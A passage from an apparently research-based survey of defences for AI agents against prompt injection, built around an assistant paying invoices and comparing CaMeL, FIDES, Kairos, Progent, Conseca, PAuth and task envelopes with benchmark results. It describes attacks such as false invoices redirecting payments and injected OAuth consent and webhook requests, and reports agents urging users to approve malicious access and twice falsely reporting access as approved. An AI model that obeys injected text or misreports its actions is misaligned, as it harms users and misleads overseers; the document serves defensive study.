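Lower attack success rates still prevent a lot of harm. The injections that Google found on the public web were mostly crude, and a well-trained model should ignore nearly all of them. Between Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, the share of successful attempts in Anthropic's coding test fell from 7.03% to 0.56%, so an attacker needs many more attempts for each success. An attacker who can't rehearse has to make those attempts where the victim can see them. David C recommends logging failed tool calls because they may reveal an attack early.

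Training can also protect against attacks that permissions don't block. Adding a false sentence to a summary requires no forbidden tool call, so only the model can keep it out. This protection also comes with the model, whereas narrower permissions require work from every company and sometimes from every service.

However, a rate is an average over the situations a tester chose, and an attacker can choose different ones. ScopeGate, the check with a list of approved accounts, refuses an unlisted account every time, provided its code is correct. Nobody can list all the emails that would fool Opus 5, so nobody can confirm that there are none, or that the next version is fooled by fewer of the kinds that matter to Ana.

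How much this matters depends on how much harm a single failure can do. David C advises that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model. Summarising public web pages, sorting mail and drafting replies for Ana to read can usually tolerate it, because the mistakes are small and she can correct them. Payments, deletions and messages containing the ledger can't tolerate it, at least where the model's judgement is the only protection. In OpenAI's tests of Astra on deliberately confusing office tasks, the rate of unauthorized transactions was still 4.3% with its default rules on when to ask the user. Ana could reasonably let an assistant with that record find the invoices and prepare the payments, as long as the account numbers came from the company's own records and not from her mailbox.

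## Can an action's rights depend on where its instructions came from?

A trained model has to judge whose instructions count while it is reading them. It would be simpler for software outside the model to record whose text the model has read and remove permissions accordingly. Ana's assistant might start with permission to make payments and lose it when it opens a stranger's email. The idea is nearly fifty years old, and its inventor had already noticed the main drawback.

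### A level that only falls

In the 1970s, designers of military computer systems worried mostly about leaks, but in 1977 Kenneth Biba looked at sabotage. One of his examples is a database of transport routes, which many unimportant programs may read but few people should be able to change, because military logistics would depend on it in an emergency. He proposed giving every program and file an integrity level. A program's level reflects how much its user is trusted, and a file's level reflects how much damage a malicious change could do.

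Under his low-water-mark rule, a program's level drops to that of the least trusted thing it has read. If a program *s* with level i(s) reads a file *o* with level i(o), its new level is

i′(s) = min(i(s), i(o))

The program may then change only files whose level is no higher than its own. A top-level program that reads a second-level file can no longer write to top-level files. It also can't start a more trusted program to do the writing. Biba proved that under these rules information never travels from a file to one with a higher level, no matter how many programs and files it passes through.

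The rule ignores what the file contains, so a harmless file lowers the program's level as much as a malicious one, and an attacker gains nothing by disguising his text. But Biba found the rule disagreeable in practice. A program can lose access to files it needs just by reading another file, and only a restart restores its level. Windows Vista later ran its browser, Internet Explorer, at a fixed low level, so that an attacker who took it over shouldn't be able to change system files.

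### Rights that depend on what has already run

Abadi and Fournet (2003), in *Access Control based on Execution History*, applied a similar idea to programs assembled from parts by different authors. Java and Microsoft's .NET already used a method called stack inspection for such programs. The stack is the list of routines that have started but not finished. The system gives each piece of code a maximum set of rights, usually based on where the code came from, and a request gets only the rights that every routine on the stack has. If untrusted code calls a trusted library, the library can't use its extra rights on that code's behalf.

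This method checks only routines that have not yet finished. Suppose a trusted routine calls a routine from an unknown website, gets back a file name, and then deletes that file. When the deletion happens, the stack contains only trusted code. An agent has the same problem because it finishes reading the email before it makes the tool call.

Abadi and Fournet's system keeps a running set of current rights and updates it whenever a piece of code runs:

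new current rights = old current rights ∩ rights of the code now running

The symbol ∩ means intersection, the rights that both sets contain. Any right the website's code lacks is removed and stays removed after that code finishes. Later code can explicitly restore rights, but only those it holds itself. A programmer who has checked the file name can then restore the right to delete, while code whose author never thought about security is protected by default.

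Hardy's compiler shows why programs need a way to restore rights. If each request had only the rights shared by the compiler and its user, nobody could have overwritten the billing file. But the compiler couldn't have written to its statistics file either, because its users had no right to that file. It would have had to restore its own right for the few lines of code that wrote the statistics. Pistoia, Banerjee and Naumann describe the history-based method as safe but note that it can block properly authorized code.

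### The intersection rule

David C quotes a version of this rule for language models, from a discussion on X between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this version, when a model processes information from a party, its privileges drop to the level of that party's privileges. A model that reads email from random outsiders should therefore have no access to privileged tools.

"Drop to" needs some care. If Ana's assistant reads an email from the company's owner, who may see everyone's salaries, it shouldn't gain that right. Taking the intersection avoids this. Let S(a) be the set of sources that influenced an action *a*, and R(p) the rights of a source *p*. Then

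Rights(a) = ⋂ R(p), over every p in S(a)

so the agent may take an action only if every source that influenced it could have taken it directly.

This rule gives different results for Ana's two runs with the auditor. In run A, only Ana influenced the request to send the ledger, and she may send it, so the system allows it. In run B, the auditor's email also influenced the request, and he has no right to send Ana's ledger anywhere, so the system refuses. The system doesn't have to decide whether the email contains an injection. *Conflux* (2026) makes the same argument. It proposes checking the set of parties behind each action, and the result depends on who influenced the action and on the current permissions, whatever form the influence took.

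The rule is useless for invoices because no supplier has the right to pay money out of the company's account. Once the assistant has read a single invoice, the intersection no longer includes the right to make payments, so the assistant can't pay any invoice, false or honest. Giving suppliers that right would let the false invoice through again.

A check can also apply more flexible rules to the set of sources. *Conflux* gives an example in which an agent may act on one person's information, or on hers combined with a second person's, but not on the second person's alone. Intersecting the sources' rights can't express this, because adding a source can only remove rights. A rule like the one in *Conflux* could let Ana's request and an invoice together justify a payment that the invoice alone couldn't. But it would also allow payment of the false invoice unless the system could establish who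 really sent it.

### Why systems assume the worst

To apply the formula, a system needs S(a), which the ideal attribution function of Siu and colleagues would supply. Nobody can reliably read S(a) from a neural network, because every word in the context can affect every later word. Systems therefore record what went into the model and treat all of it as an influence.

The usual record is an integrity label, a mark on data that shows how far its source may influence actions. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) mostly uses two labels, trusted and untrusted. Anything a model produces from both kinds of data is untrusted. A label can also list everyone who may have written the data. If Alice and Bob may have written one text, and Bob and Carol another, then all three may have contributed to a summary of both. The rights shared by all possible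 writers shrink as the list grows, so these labels contain the information the intersection rule needs.

In an ordinary agent, one untrusted email makes every later tool call untrusted, much as in Biba's rule. Costa and colleagues tested checks based on this principle on the AgentDojo benchmark, using OpenAI's GPT-4o. Without checks, 152 injections succeeded. None succeeded when the software tracked labels and blocked consequential actions that untrusted text might have influenced. But with these checks, even when no attack was under way, the agent completed 37.5% of the banking tasks, down from 98.8%, and 20.0% of the Slack tasks, down from 93.3%. The completion rate for travel tasks barely fell, because most of their tools could accept untrusted input as long as nothing confidential leaked.

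Much of this loss comes from overestimating the influence. An email may have had no effect on a tool call, but the system can't rule it out. Costa and colleagues mention a remedy from earlier work, which is to identify the texts that seem to matter and run the model again with only those, so that the new answer can't depend on the rest.

Another remedy is to keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. The software can then rule out the email's influence on the choice, because the model never received it. Rajani and colleagues could track influence exactly, because their programs were code that anyone can inspect. Nobody can inspect a model that way, but keeping text out of its context gives some of the same certainty.

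### Deciding before reading

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from a principle close to Biba's: once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger a consequential action. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current models can guarantee this, so they describe six more limited designs.

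| Design | How it works | What outside text can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | The results, but not the agent's next action |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading anything | The contents of those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and gives a restricted answer | The answer about that document |
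| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, and another without tools reads the untrusted text | The values that the reading model extracts |
| Code, then execute | The planning model writes a complete program first | The values that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's message before the model writes its reply | Depends on the rest of the design |

The last design addresses injections in the user's own message, as when a customer tries to talk a car dealer's chatbot into a discount.

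Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate map-reduce with a user who asks an agent to find the files containing this month's invoices and email the information to the accounts department. In an ordinary agent, one malicious file could redirect the whole job. With map-reduce, a separate model reads each file and outputs only whether it is an invoice. The worst a malicious file can do is pass as an invoice, and they note that an attacker could do the same by supplying a real one. Their agent only collects and emails invoice information, whereas Ana wants her assistant to pay the invoices.

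### CaMeL

The dual LLM design is Willison's, from 2023. Debenedetti and colleagues developed it in 2025 into CaMeL, which also uses the "code, then execute" design. For Ana's request, the planning model might write a program like this:

```
messages = search_mail("invoice", this_month)
for m in messages:
    bill = extract(m, "supplier, amount, account")
    pay(bill.account, bill.amount)
```

As *CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposed extension of CaMeL, describes the original system, it would handle the request in four steps:

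1. **Planning.** The planning model receives Ana's request and none of her email. It writes the program in a restricted form of Python.
2. **Execution.** An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. It tags each value with its sources and with the people who may read it.
3. **Extraction.** For the "extract" line, a second language model reads one message and returns the details. It has no tools, and the planning model doesn't see its answer. The interpreter stores each detail with the tags of the message it came from.
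4. **Policy.** Before each tool call, the interpreter gives the call, its arguments and their tags to a policy, a short Python function that allows or denies the call.

The email asking for the ledger now has no effect, because no line of the program sends the ledger anywhere and the planning model finished the program before any software opened the mailbox. The false invoice could still work, because the program pays whatever account the invoice lists. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) notes that separating the planner from the data doesn't necessarily prevent this kind of manipulation. To stop it, CaMeL needs the tags, which show that the account number came from an email, so that a policy can block the payment.

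*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) expresses CaMeL in a small formal language and proves a version of noninterference: an attacker who changes untrusted data cannot change any value that tests as trusted. The proof assumes that the labels are correct.

CaMeL's main drawback is that the planner has to choose every step in advance. It can write "if the invoice is over 1,000 euros, ask Ana", but it can't plan the tasks on a to-do list it hasn't read. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which adapts the design to groups of agents, predicts that this drawback will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code, but better models won't help with a task whose steps exist only in the untrusted text.

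### FIDES

FIDES, a system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the planner work one step at a time. When a tool returns untrusted data, the software stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name, while trusted data stays visible. The planner can pass the variable to another tool without reading it or have a second model process it. It can also read the contents itself, but then its whole context becomes untrusted and the policy blocks most consequential actions.

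Each argument of a tool call has its own label, so a policy for sending messages can require a trusted recipient but accept untrusted text in the body. The definition by Siu and colleagues lacked this kind of record of which source may decide which detail.

FIDES also allows some decisions that depend on untrusted text. Suppose a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar entry if there is one:

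1. The agent fetches the emails, and the software hides them in a variable.
2. The second model reads them and must answer yes or no.
3. The planner sees only this answer, which carries one bit of information.
4. If the answer is yes, the second model extracts the date, time and participants into another hidden variable.
5. The planner passes that variable to the calendar tool.

An attacker can cause a false "yes" but can't fit an instruction into it, so the operator's policy can allow the agent to act on the answer.

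On AgentDojo, FIDES with its policies stopped every attack. It completed 52.5% of banking tasks and 47.6% of Slack tasks, compared with 37.5% and 20.0% for the ordinary agent under the same kind of checks. It did worse on travel tasks, at 41%, because GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, the figure rose to 68%. Many of the remaining failures were by design. Several banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which FIDES prevents.

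The absence of successful attacks shows only that the enforcement works when the labels are right. Costa and colleagues labelled a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. A company has no such list of future attacks, so it could wrongly trust a field that an attacker can write to. The policy checks matter too, because 21 attacks succeeded when the variables were used without them.

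### Kairos

CaMeL and FIDES both require developers to rebuild the agent, and their policies cover only the tools the agent declares, so a script that the agent writes and runs could bypass those policies. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) puts the reference monitor outside the agent. The agent runs unmodified in a virtual machine, a simulated computer whose only way out is through the monitor, which checks each network request and each change to the user's files.

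A fixed policy refuses an action if a rule forbids it, and releases it if the values that control it, such as a recipient or a command, came from a trusted source and the data is allowed to go to its destination. The monitor holds all other actions while the agent continues, and file changes go to a temporary copy. An "oracle", which may be another language model or a person, releases or refuses each held action before it becomes irreversible.

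Waiting can reveal an attack. In Hempel and colleagues' example, an online guide tells a coding agent to install a script that runs whenever someone saves a version of the project. Many honest guides do the same, so the monitor holds the change. When the agent later saves its work, the script runs and tries to send a private key to an outside server. The policy blocks the key's release, and the oracle then discards the script.

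The monitor sits outside the agent, so it can't follow a value through the model. Instead, it checks whether each steering value matches one that the agent received from a trusted source, ignoring differences in capitalisation and spacing. If the agent rewrites a value, the monitor no longer recognises it, so it holds a legitimate action if the value was trusted and may let the value out if it was secret. Hempel and colleagues therefore assume that a hijacked agent doesn't deliberately disguise data. Their results on whether the check decides correctly depend on this assumption, but their guarantee that nothing leaves unchecked does not.

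They compared Kairos with CaMeL on AgentDojo, with GPT-4.1 as the agent:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% | 59.8% |
| CaMeL with its policies | 0.2% | 38.0% | 40.7% |
| Kairos, refusing every held action | About the same as Kairos | 42.7% | 34.7% |
| Kairos with a language model as oracle | 2.7% | 85.1% | 69.5% |

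The strict version of Kairos completes about as many tasks as CaMeL, so most of the difference comes from the oracle. The oracle is a language model that reads some of the attacker's text, so an attacker can try to influence its decisions. When an automated attacker rewrote each injection over six rounds, 8.8% of attacks succeeded, compared with 52.4% against an undefended agent. The successful attacks targeted tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document, and the oracle treated the document's instructions as the user's. Hempel and colleagues expect an attacker who knows the oracle to succeed more often.

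The comparison also puts CaMeL at some disadvantage. No person was available to approve blocked actions, and the competing team ran the tests, trying each configuration only once. Hempel and colleagues left CaMeL out of their tests on AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks, because it commits to a program before starting. Kairos reduced successful attacks there from 37.8% to 1.7%, but it completed only 37.1% of tasks under attack, compared with 55.5% for the undefended agent.

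### From benchmarks to products

Products still rely mostly on asking the user to approve actions. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) lists OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's computer-use agent and GitHub Copilot as agents that wait for a person to confirm consequential actions. In the code editor Visual Studio Code, for example, Copilot's chat assistant can run read-only tools without asking, but it asks before using others. Several of the same researchers also worked on FIDES, whose code Microsoft has published with a tutorial.

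Coding agents would be an obvious place to use the newer designs, but *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) points out that nobody has tested how well those designs work in software repositories. Repository documentation is full of commands that the agent is supposed to run, so a rule against following untrusted text could block much of its job. Hempel and colleagues built Kairos for coding agents, but their security tests used simulated tools in place of real files and network traffic.

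Overhead may matter as well. CaMeL uses nearly three times as much model input and output as an ordinary agent, according to its developers' figures, cited by Hempel and colleagues. Kairos adds 17.7% when there is no attack.

### The account that only the invoice contains

All these systems can detect that the account number on Ana's invoice came from an email, but not whether it belongs to the supplier. Like ScopeGate's fixed list, a policy that refuses every account number from email would block an honest payment when a supplier really does change banks. For that payment to go through, someone has to decide that this untrusted account number is good enough to act on. Information-flow theory calls this decision endorsement. It changes the data's label from untrusted to trusted, so whoever makes it takes responsibility for the data.

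FIDES lets an operator endorse data by type, for example by accepting any yes-or-no answer. This works because such an answer is too small to contain an instruction. An eight-digit account number is also too small, at less than 27 bits, but an attacker who supplies their own account number can still receive a payment.

With Kairos, the oracle endorses data. If the company's records are a trusted source, the monitor holds the payment because the new account number matches nothing in them. A language model acting as the oracle then has Ana's request to pay the invoices and an invoice that lists this account. It could reasonably release the payment, since nothing in its input shows that the invoice is false, and a more capable model would have the same information.

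Prudentia, a system by Kolluri and colleagues, extends FIDES by letting the agent ask the user to endorse a variable's contents before opening it. If an email contains a to-do list of ten items, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate actions. On AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1% of tasks with no human involvement, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an ordinary agent that asks before every consequential action. When counting requests to the user, the researchers assumed an honest setting in which the user would agree.

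Endorsing a whole email would be dangerous for Ana because the planner would then treat all of it as trusted, including any sentence she overlooked or the sender had hidden. She needs to endorse something much smaller, such as "this account belongs to this supplier". Kolluri and colleagues decided against a similar blanket permission for private data because whether sharing it is right depends on the situation. The same reasoning seems to apply to account numbers.

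Ana also needs grounds for endorsing it. Abadi and Fournet allow code to restore only rights that it holds itself. By that standard Ana qualifies because she may make payments, while the supplier and the attacker don't. But being allowed to pay doesn't mean she knows whose account it is. The supplier knows that and has no authority over her money. A sound endorsement needs both the authority and the knowledge, so Ana has to get the supplier's confirmation through a channel that the sender of the invoice doesn't control.

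Most months she can avoid the question, because the planner can take account numbers from the company's records and use the invoices only for amounts and suppliers' names. But a new supplier has no account or phone number on file, so someone has to find contact details somewhere other than the invoice.

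## Can the user's task set the limits of what the agent may do?

Ana's request reaches her assistant before any invoice does, and no outsider wrote it. If software could turn that request into a list of permitted actions before the assistant opened the mailbox, no email could add to the list. A permission check could then distinguish the two runs involving the auditor, because Ana asked the assistant to send the ledger in only one of them.

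### The task envelope

A **task envelope** is the set of concrete actions, with their argument values, that a user's task authorizes. In run A, the only action in the envelope is sending the ledger to the auditor's address. In run B, Ana asked only for invoice payments, so the envelope contains no emails. A reference monitor compares each request with the envelope and blocks any request outside it.

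Write E(t) for the envelope of task *t*. The agent's requests R(t, x) still depend on the outside text *x*, but the only ones that take effect are those in

R(t, x) ∩ E(t)

Because *x* doesn't appear in E(t), an outsider can influence which permitted actions the agent takes but can't add new ones. The outsider still partly controls Ana's principal, but only within the limits of her request.

This works only if outside text has no effect on the envelope. Software therefore has to set the envelope before the agent reads anything from outside, and store it where the agent can't change it. Mellafe Zuvic calls it circular to let a model set its own limits, since the injection that corrupts a call could corrupt the limits too. His ScopeGate checks calls against lists written by the operator, and none of its rules may come from a model's output, even indirectly. That would rule out a list of approved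 accounts that a model had compiled months earlier.

### An experiment with browser agents

Hossen (2026), in *The Agent Clicks Approve*, tested a task envelope on browser agents, which read web pages, click buttons and submit forms. Such an agent often works in a browser where the user is already signed in, so websites treat its requests as the user's. The experiment covered two actions that give an outsider lasting access:

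- **Access grant.** An outside program asks for access to the user's account, and a consent page shows the request with an approval button. Many services handle this through a standard called OAuth. The user had asked only for a summary of a page about a billing export. A note on that page presented an access review as a step holding up the work and linked to the consent page.
- **Webhook registration.** A webhook is a web address to which a service sends an account's events, such as new bills, from then on. The user had asked the agent to complete any pending setup tasks in a guide. A note in the guide listed an address on an outside server.

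Neither note told the agent to disregard its task. The agents ran on browser-use, an open-source framework, with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the model. Hossen hosted all the pages on a local server. The server recorded each approval or registration and classified it as unauthorized if the user's task hadn't authorized that program and account, or that web address.

In the protected runs, the server compared each request with the envelope before acting on it.

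| Type of run | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Attack: the page asks for something the task doesn't authorize | Completed in 73 of 73 runs | Agent sent the request in 70 of 70 runs, and none completed |
| Authorized: the task names the action and its values | Completed in 19 of 19 | Completed in 73 of 73 |
| Near miss: the task names one account and the page another | Not tested | Haiku 4.5 sent the request in 5 of 5 runs and GPT-5.5 in 0 of 8, and none completed |
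| Benign: the attack task with a harmless page | Agent sent no request in 19 runs | Agent sent no request in 73 runs |

The 73 successful attacks consisted of 53 access grants and 20 webhook registrations. In every access grant, the consent page displayed a code containing the word "privileged", and in ten cases the page also asked the reader to review the request before approving.

The authorized runs are needed to show that this check could distinguish authorized requests from attacks, because a check that refused everything would also have stopped the attacks. The near misses show that an envelope must name the account as well as the program. GPT-5.5 reported that the page specified the wrong account, but Haiku 4.5 tried to approve the page's account every time, and an envelope that named only the program would have allowed those approvals.

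Hossen also put the policy in Haiku's prompt, telling the model that only the user's task, not page text, could authorize an approval. Seven of ten access-grant attacks still succeeded, and one of ten authorized runs failed. With the same instruction, only one of ten attacks succeeded on a version of the pages that named each party's role in the page addresses, marked the note as untrusted in the page's code and used terms such as "OAuth consent". Both rates are rough because each comes from ten runs. The lower one is also a poor guide to real use, because an attacker wouldn't label his own note as untrusted.

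The agents were just as easily fooled with the envelope check in place. Over the 70 attack runs they sent 103 requests, because some tried again after a refusal. In 49 of the 53 access-grant attacks that the server blocked, the agent's final answer told the user to approve the access review. A user who followed that advice would be approving it personally, and the service would have no grounds to refuse. In two more runs, the agent wrongly reported the access as approved.

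The service performs the check because a monitor on the agent's side may detect only a button click. The service's record of the pending request contains the program and the account, so the service can compare both with the envelope.

### What the experiment leaves open

The perfect score with the check follows almost entirely from the design, because both attack tasks had an empty envelope and the form with the check was the only way to perform the action. On a real website, an attacker could look for another page with a similar effect and no check.

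Hossen wrote the envelope by hand in some runs and used a program to derive it from the task in the others. The program recognised only the two sentence forms used in the authorized runs and returned an empty envelope for everything else. The experiment therefore shows that a service can enforce a correct envelope, but not that software can produce one from an ordinary request.

The server also had no login step and received each envelope directly. A real service would have to know that an agent was acting and get the envelope through a channel that web pages can't write to. The envelope didn't cover the scope of an access grant (how much access the program gets). The server checked only that the approved scope matched the pending request, and an attacker who runs the program can request any scope.

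The attack rate is also limited evidence, because it comes from one note per scenario and two models older than Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. In a side test on the labelled pages, a less direct note in small print led Haiku 4.5 to approve access in 4 of 10 runs and GPT-5.4 in none.

### Who writes the envelope?

An operator's fixed rules are the easiest to protect from injection, but they are the same for every task. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, note that a $500 spending limit doesn't entitle an agent to pay $499 when the user asked it to pay $100. Fixed rules work better as an outer boundary. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* proposes a ceiling for each job role, within which a classifier chooses narrower permissions for each task.

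Users could also choose the permissions themselves. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, try to make this manageable with a method modelled on phone permissions:

1. The software groups an application's functions by their existing OAuth scopes, such as reading mail or sending it.
2. It ranks a group as more sensitive if it covers more functions.
3. The agent submits a plan for the user's request, and the software calculates the least sensitive set of groups that covers the plan.
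4. The user approves any groups not already granted, and the software blocks every call outside them.

When Zhu and colleagues had language models choose permissions, proprietary models reached 70% to 83% of the optimum and open-source models reached 20% to 34%. In a simulation of three months' Gmail use, MiniScope prompted for confirmation 18% to 60% of the time, depending on the type of user.

MiniScope's permissions don't include argument values. If Ana lets her assistant send email for any reason, it can send the ledger to anyone. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their system doesn't directly prevent attacks within a granted permission. The agent that writes the plan may also have read an attacker's text, so Ana would have to notice when the agent asks for a permission the task doesn't need.

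The smallest set of permissions sufficient for a task may not be unique. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss this. For example, the assistant might be able to find the invoices in either Ana's mailbox or the company's shared drive. Access to one doesn't include access to the other, so least privilege alone doesn't determine which to grant.

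### Policies that a model writes

In *Contextual Agent Security*, Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) use a language model to write a policy for each request. Their system, Conseca, gives this model the request and any context the developer trusts, such as email addresses and folder names, but not the contents of emails. The model writes a rule for each tool, with a reason, and ordinary software enforces the rules.

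In one example, Alice asks her agent to answer urgent work emails. The policy lets it send mail from her account to her employer's addresses if the subject contains "urgent", and prohibits deleting anything. The policy is too strict because it would block a reply with the subject "Server down". It is also too loose because the pattern, as printed, only requires "@work.com" to appear somewhere in the recipient's address, so it would allow mail to an address ending in "@work.com.example.net". *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) cites a study in which frontier models made both kinds of error, leaving out permissions that tasks needed and granting sensitive or unused ones.

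In a small test with 20 tasks, the agent completed 12.0 on average with Conseca and 14.0 with no policy. It completed 12.2 with a fixed policy that allowed everything except deletion, and none with one that prohibited all changes. The test also included a planted email with an instruction to forward messages about security flaws. Without a policy, the agent followed the instruction even when the user had only asked it to sort mail. Conseca blocked the forwarding for every task except "perform the tasks in urgent emails".

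Conseca depends on developers to decide correctly what to trust. Its prototype trusts file names, for example, even though a stranger may have chosen the name of a saved attachment.

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, allow the policy to change while the agent works, in five steps:

1. A language model writes an initial policy from the user's request and the list of tools. The software blocks any call that the policy doesn't allow.
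2. After each call, the model decides whether the policy may need an update, without seeing the result of the call.
3. If so, the model reads the result and proposes a new policy.
4. A solver, a program that answers questions of formal logic, compares the two policies. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, then the new policy P′ is a narrowing when A(P′) ⊆ A(P), and an expansion otherwise.
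5. A narrowing takes effect immediately. An expansion needs approval, either from a person or from a rule set in advance.

Without approval, then, the set of permitted calls can only shrink, even if an injection controls the model that writes the policies.

On the AgentDojo benchmark, with GPT-4o as both agent and policy writer, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. The initial policy alone reduced it to 2.5%. On another benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In these tests, the software approved every expansion, to simulate a careless user. The figures therefore measure how well the model wrote policies despite the injected text, and don't test the guarantee. Attacks aimed at the policy writer raised the success rate only slightly.

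With human review of the initial policy and every expansion, no AgentDojo attack succeeded. But Shi and colleagues assumed that the reviewer had strong security awareness and would never allow payments to unrestricted recipients or approve a malicious address.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that hostile tool results could lead Progent to relax its policy. The objection holds when software approves every relaxation. When a person approves them, the solver flags the change, and the protection depends on that person's judgement.

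Operators can add fixed rules that take priority over the model's policy. Shi and colleagues claim that the combination never allows more than the fixed rules do, but this doesn't follow from their procedure. If the fixed rules neither allow nor forbid a call, the model's policy decides and may allow it, so only the operator's prohibitions are certain to hold.

### Values that the agent has to look up

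A request can determine a value without stating it. Sharma and colleagues use the example of a user who asks an agent to pay a quarter of her Citi balance from her Chase account. Under their system, PAuth, each service receives the task and uses its own language model to work out which call to expect, before the agent starts. Chase expects a transfer to Citi of

Citi balance / 4

Citi signs the balance it reports, so the agent can't alter it unnoticed. If the balance is $400, Chase accepts a payment of $100 to Citi. It refuses $101, or $100 to anyone else, unless the user approves the change.

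In tests, PAuth accepted all 100 legitimate tasks and blocked all 634 adversarial calls, which changed a value, substituted a tool or skipped a condition. The researchers built this test set themselves, and they assume that the user's task is unambiguous and that each service reports its own data truthfully.

PAuth would help Ana if she asked the assistant to pay each supplier at the account in the company's records, but not if she told it to use the account on each invoice. Her mail server could sign a statement that an invoice arrived with a particular account number, but the statement would be just as true of the false invoice.

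### Tasks that leave the values open

The webhook task in Hossen's experiment is to complete any pending setup tasks, and it doesn't name a web address. Its envelope is therefore empty, and the service refuses the registration whether or not the address in the guide is genuine. The user has to repeat the request with the address included. In the experiment, every address listed in a guide belonged to the attacker, so the results don't show how much legitimate work this policy would block.

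Conseca has the same problem when a user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in a manager's email. Tsai and Bagdasarian withhold the email from the policy writer to protect it from injection, but without the email, the policy writer can't predict what the tasks will require.

Shi and colleagues illustrate the alternative with a user who asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. The initial policy allows the agent only to find her email. The list includes a Slack summary of the user's recent emails, so the policy has to expand. One of those emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Both requests arrive in tool results, and the solver would classify both as expansions. That classification doesn't show which one the user would want, so whoever approves expansions has to decide.

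Only 6% of Progent's policy updates on AgentDojo expanded the agent's permissions. But Shi and colleagues say that many of the benchmark's tasks state their goals clearly, so open-ended work would probably need more expansions.

Ana's request to pay this month's invoices doesn't specify any accounts. If the initial policy allows payments to any account, it already allows payments to the attacker's. After reading the false invoice, the policy writer might restrict payments to the attacker's account, and the solver would accept the change automatically because it narrows the policy. If the policy allows no payments until the account numbers are known, it has to be expanded for every invoice, and Ana has to approve each expansion.

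This dilemma arises whenever a task needs a value that appears only in text an outsider can write. If the envelope depends on the user's request alone, it must either exclude that value, which blocks legitimate work, or admit every value the text might contain, including the attacker's. If the envelope can change after the agent reads the text, whoever wrote the text can influence the change. As with the oracle in Kairos, a more capable model wouldn't solve this.

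*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) likewise argues that useful agents need authority that can change, and proposes treating consequential changes more strictly than minor ones. CapScope, Bouras and colleagues' system for coding agents, sets a fixed ceiling on authority for the whole job but lets the lead agent choose how much to pass on with each piece of work. An injection could influence that choice but couldn't exceed the ceiling. This is enough only if the worst action the ceiling allows is tolerable.

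The other way out is to get the missing value from a source that outsiders can't change. Ana could do this by wording her request more carefully:

| Ana's request | False invoice | Supplier's genuine new account |
|---|---|---|
| "Pay this month's invoices", allowing only values she states | Refused | Refused |
| "Pay this month's invoices", allowing any account | Paid | Paid |
| "Pay this month's invoices to the accounts in our records" | Refused | Refused |
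| The same, plus one new account that she has confirmed by phone | Refused | Paid |

The first version blocks every payment, including those to suppliers whose accounts haven't changed. The third pays those suppliers and leaves only new or changed accounts to Ana. In the last version, she uses information from outside the invoice to endorse one account number before the assistant starts.

### Harm from many permitted actions

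An envelope that only lists permitted actions doesn't limit how often the agent takes them. Tsai and Bagdasarian give the example of email, where sending one message is harmless but flooding people's inboxes is not. Conseca judges each action separately. Tsai and Bagdasarian suggest extending its policies to sequences of actions, but expect this to be difficult because there are many possible sequences and they can be any length.

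ScopeGate's payment ceiling has the same gap because it applies to each payment separately. Suppose the ceiling is 5,000 euros and a dishonest supplier on the approved list sends Ana 30 invoices for 4,900 euros each. Every payment passes, and the company loses 147,000 euros.

To prevent this, the monitor could keep a running total. If the assistant has already made payments a₁ to aₙ and the budget for the period is B, the monitor allows another payment *a* only if

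a₁ + … + aₙ + a ≤ B

With a budget of 40,000 euros and no other payments, the monitor would block the ninth invoice, after a loss of 39,200 euros. But honest suppliers would then go unpaid until somebody raised the limit. A separate budget for each supplier would reduce the loss further and keep one supplier from using up everyone else's share.

Similar limits on the number of messages, recipients or records could stop an agent from sending a flood of email or leaking a ledger a few lines at a time. They wouldn't stop an attack that needs only one action, such as a single email with the whole ledger attached. Replacing a genuine invoice with a false one for the same amount also wouldn't change the total.

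The monitor also has to keep a combined total across sessions and agents. If a company ran ten assistants and gave each a budget of 40,000 euros, an attacker who reached all of them could take up to 400,000 euros. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) examines a related problem, in which permissions held by different agents in a company combine in unintended ways. It proposes analysing the combinations at the design stage to find those that need approval or a redesign.

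Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and named limits on accumulated actions as one of the two main unresolved gaps in agent authorization. The published tests of Conseca, Progent and ScopeGate don't include such limits, so they don't show how many attacks a limit would catch or how much legitimate work it would interrupt.

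## Can tokens or the user's approval show a service what the user wanted?

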